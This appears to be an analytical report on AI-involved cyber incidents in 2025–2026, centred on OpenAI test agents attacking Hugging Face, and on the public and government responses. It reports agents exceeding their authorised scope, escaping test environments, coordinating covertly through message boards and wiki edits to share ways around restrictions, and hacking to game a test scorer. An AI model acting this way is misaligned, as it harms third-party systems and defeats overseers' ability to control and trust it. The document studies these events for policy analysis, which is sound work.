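A break-in is harder to explain away than a test score, so real incidents might produce agreement where capability milestones have not. From late 2025 onwards, AI systems took part in a series of real attacks, most of which drew little response. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 drew a large response, but by December it had led to many more letters, hearings and promises than binding rules.

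### Incidents that people soon forgot

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages, but a writer on AI policy recalls in *What Makes a Warning Shot?* that the urgency was gone within a month. The US government's biggest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

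A more damaging attack got less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities, and AI did about 75% of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The security firm Dragos described another breach, at a large Mexican water utility. The attackers had not set out to reach the systems that run physical equipment, but Claude identified those systems and made a plan to get into them, which failed.

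In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment. A tester had asked the model to try to escape, but it then posted on public web pages without being asked. On 1 July, news broke of JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker that the security company Sysdig thought might be the first to run on AI from start to finish. The news got little attention outside the specialist press.

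The escape drew little response, but Mythos itself drew a strong one. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how the model's hacking ability alarmed American security officials and financial regulators. In early June, President Trump ordered the government to set up a classified process for testing such models, though companies could choose whether to take part. Later that week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on a related model, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. It lifted the controls two weeks later. The controls were probably the strongest action any government took on advanced AI in 2026, and they came before the attack on Hugging Face.

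### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on one task. Many tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents had learned in training to keep trying.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
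|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents posting messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and the security team makes repairs |
| 8 July | Agents in the resumed tests set up a new message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12 July | Most of the agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
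| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by an AI system, without knowing whose |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, accounted for roughly 5%, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

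METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked. Early reports had said they were trying to steal the answers, but within hours the agents had worked out a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they gained nothing from days of hacking.

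OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI says the people who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, although another team had seen signs of it. An alert in June did not stop the testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI seems to have lacked the kind of alarm Grace thought most useful, one that reaches people in other parts of the building.

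The independent account has gaps. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove unpublished information. METR says the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say these agents were often unreliable. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly out of worry that it would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of the weeks before 7 July and of the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

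### More cases came to light

The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies. It blamed an outside firm's mistake in setting up the tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. Meta revealed a case two days later.

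Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, if each case was a single run. At that rate, a company that runs 100,000 tests should expect about two intrusions. The British figure is 8%. The two rates can't be compared directly because the tests differed, but they show that the risk depends heavily on how a test is set up.

In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI also confirmed an earlier attack on the software service RubyGems, though it said the agents had done only "benign tasks". 80,000 Hours, which campaigns for more attention to these risks, lists further cases involving a gym's booking site and an Australian government health site.

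This run of disclosures shows that counting only the incidents that make news can badly underestimate how often they happen. Several of the incidents had happened before July, and companies found others because they started looking, so the disclosures don't show that such incidents suddenly became more common.

### Competing readings

Nate Soares, who directs MIRI, called the attack a warning shot. In a July report carried by WTOP, he said the lesson was "to not make them smarter", which would probably need international cooperation. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, stressed that nobody had intended the attack and that it did real harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

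John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, saw less cause for alarm. He pointed out that the abilities that let a model attack a network also help people defend one. He also thought the episode suited a company preparing to sell shares.

Facts that have come out since July make it hard to dismiss the attack as publicity. Hugging Face reported it first, and OpenAI later had to admit that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Thickstun's point about defence is stronger. It gives reason to think networks can survive capable AI, but it doesn't explain why a company's own agents attacked a business nobody had told them to attack.

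Others treated the attack as a matter for computer security. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, advised companies to ask whether they could spot an AI inside their networks and shut it down fast. This is sensible advice whatever the cause of an attack. OpenAI had also weakened its usual safeguards and asked the models to hack, which supports this reading. But the unauthorised messages began in May, during training and before these tests, so the hacking test can't be the whole explanation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That makes malice less likely, but an agent could still attack another company without malice if doing so helped it complete a task.

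Nearly everyone accepted that something serious had happened, but their different readings of it led them to favour opposite policies. Soares wants AI companies to stop making models smarter. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants unrestricted open models, because the leading American models had refused to help analyse the attack and his staff had to use a Chinese one. Platformer reports that within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, more than 40 organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance to promote open security tools. But Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models.

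### What the companies did

OpenAI locked away the internal model and isolated its tests more strictly. It had paused work in August and did so again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around its internet controls and that OpenAI would pause most other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

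All these steps were voluntary, and OpenAI could decide for itself when to end them.

Other steps required less of the people who took them. On 28 July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included Amodei and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, asked the US government to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The letter was about AI that helps to build AI, not agents that escape from tests, so the attack may explain the letter's timing better than its content. On 27 August, more than 100 companies signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, which contained no binding commitments.

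Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Altman agreed. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Csernatoni warns that such calls could become "performative restraint" while the companies still define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. Outside evaluators would be a good answer to her concern only once they have real access.

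### What governments did

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | Called Altman in for a briefing |
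| 3 August | 15 Republican state attorneys general | Demanded that OpenAI preserve its records |
| 10 August | 30 House Democrats | Sent OpenAI 23 questions, and later called its reply insufficient |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator sets rules |
| 10 September | Republican Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an investigation of OpenAI |
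| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs | Held a hearing on "rogue AI" |

Both parties were concerned and agreed that OpenAI had questions to answer, but they did not agree on slowing AI down. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether a slowdown would hand China the lead. Altman declined to attend the hearing. Hawley suggested making developers liable for damage their systems cause.

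A court might act before Congress does. The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

The White House preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. Trump rejected calls for guardrails in September, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* notes that he called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September he nevertheless signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized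 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

In July, Soares called for talks with China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two countries. These could help in an emergency, but they don't restrict what either country builds.

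The state laws with firm deadlines for reporting incidents, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both predate the attack. Existing rules are also poorly suited to it. Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, said most of them don't cover models that a company uses only internally. According to The Next Web, Europe's reporting rules may also not cover the model that did most of the hacking.

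### What had lasted by December

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But many communities object to data centers for reasons unrelated to rogue agents, so the poll is weak evidence that voters want AI safety laws.

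House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus is supposed to find out why and advise Congress. It can't compel a company to do anything, but some legislators now have a plan for responding to the next incident.

Congress had not passed a law in response. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a way to switch systems off. Members disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws.

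Four and a half months is too short to conclude that Congress won't act, since even the Montreal Protocol took two years. But an AI capability that doubles every four months would have more than doubled while Congress considered drafts.

### Public opinion

Americans were already worried about AI before the attack. When Chapman University ran its annual survey of fears in spring 2026, fears about AI reached the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of it harming the economy ranked seventh.

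Several pollsters asked about the survival of humanity after the attack.

| Poll in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | Half |
| Poll reported by Anadolu, September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac, September | They are concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
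| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The Anadolu figure comes from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the Quinnipiac figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The answers range from 33% to 73% within a few weeks, mostly because people are much readier to say they are "concerned" than to say the risk is "high". A change of wording can therefore shift the results more than the attack plausibly could. To measure the attack's effect, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after July. Even then, the effect would be hard to isolate, because the September polls also followed public warnings from the heads of AI companies.

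One result that does fit the attack is that 73% of Americans in the October poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That was a higher share than for any other danger the pollsters reported, including job losses (65%).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a September poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control. The parties differ less on AI than on many issues, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

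These results also bear on pluralistic ignorance, because by October no politician who read the news could easily believe that worry about AI was unusual. If hidden worry had been the main obstacle to action, the polls should have greatly reduced that obstacle. Disagreement about the remedy, fear of losing to China and the president's opposition, which a survey can't remove, all remained.

### Why people noticed this incident

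*What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers several explanations for why this incident drew wide attention. It made a good story, like science fiction come true. Leading AI companies, which carry authority on the subject, said that it mattered, and they may also have helped by publishing technical details. The paper adds that the hacking was unusually advanced. Others stressed that no human had directed the attack.

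| Incident | Who told the public | Who directed it | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | A hacking group | Several successful break-ins |
| Mexican agencies | Smaller security firms | A human attacker | Hundreds of millions of stolen records |
| Mythos escape | Anthropic, in a long document | A tester asked for the escape | None reported |
| JadePuffer | Sysdig | Apparently AI throughout | A ransomware attack |
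| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nobody | Limited private data |

The amount of damage clearly doesn't explain the difference, because the Mexican breach did far more harm. An authoritative source isn't enough, since people forgot GTG-1002 within weeks even though it had one and made front pages. Autonomy isn't enough either, if Sysdig was right about JadePuffer. The Hugging Face attack combined all the supposed causes, and with only five incidents we can't tell which cause mattered most.

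Two other differences may have helped. When people direct an attack, the AI looks like a tool and the police look for the culprit. At Hugging Face there was no human attacker, so politicians turned to OpenAI, which had run the test. It was an identifiable company with a chief executive, and they could demand its records. Unlike GTG-1002, the Hugging Face incident also kept producing news. Investigators published their reports in August, and in September researchers revealed the wiki edits and Hawley opened his inquiry.

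The writer concludes that people have to engineer warning shots by bringing important incidents to light and explaining them well. This is useful advice, but it is worrying that warnings depend on it. OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had reported the attack, and outsiders had to find the wiki edits. If the victim had been a small business that never noticed the attack, the public might not have learned of it.

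### How much the incident changed

Anthropic's review, the House bill, the lawsuit and the inquiries into OpenAI were clearly responses to the attack. OpenAI says the attack also led it to strengthen its safeguards, but it cites the abilities of its upcoming Astra model as a separate reason.

The cause of the accord is harder to identify. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg had reported that the White House was considering a self-regulatory body for advanced AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The attack or the September calls for a slowdown may have sped up an existing plan.

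Later promises often also had other causes. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, said in November that one of its first hearings would examine AI risks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that she was responding to government tests from the spring in which investigators got four chatbots to help plan attacks. In the same weeks, a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive gave Congress a different reason to distrust AI companies.

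Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, had expected something like this. He said in July that the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came soon after Mythos and the two together made the trend clear. This fits Birkland's finding that a shock has more effect when people have already prepared for change.

The most specific sign of the attack in government policy is a small one, a set of deadlines that the companies that had signed the accord agreed on when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By then the companies will also announce how they plan to make sure that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards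 for such controls in place. The accord gives nobody the power to penalise a company that misses a deadline.
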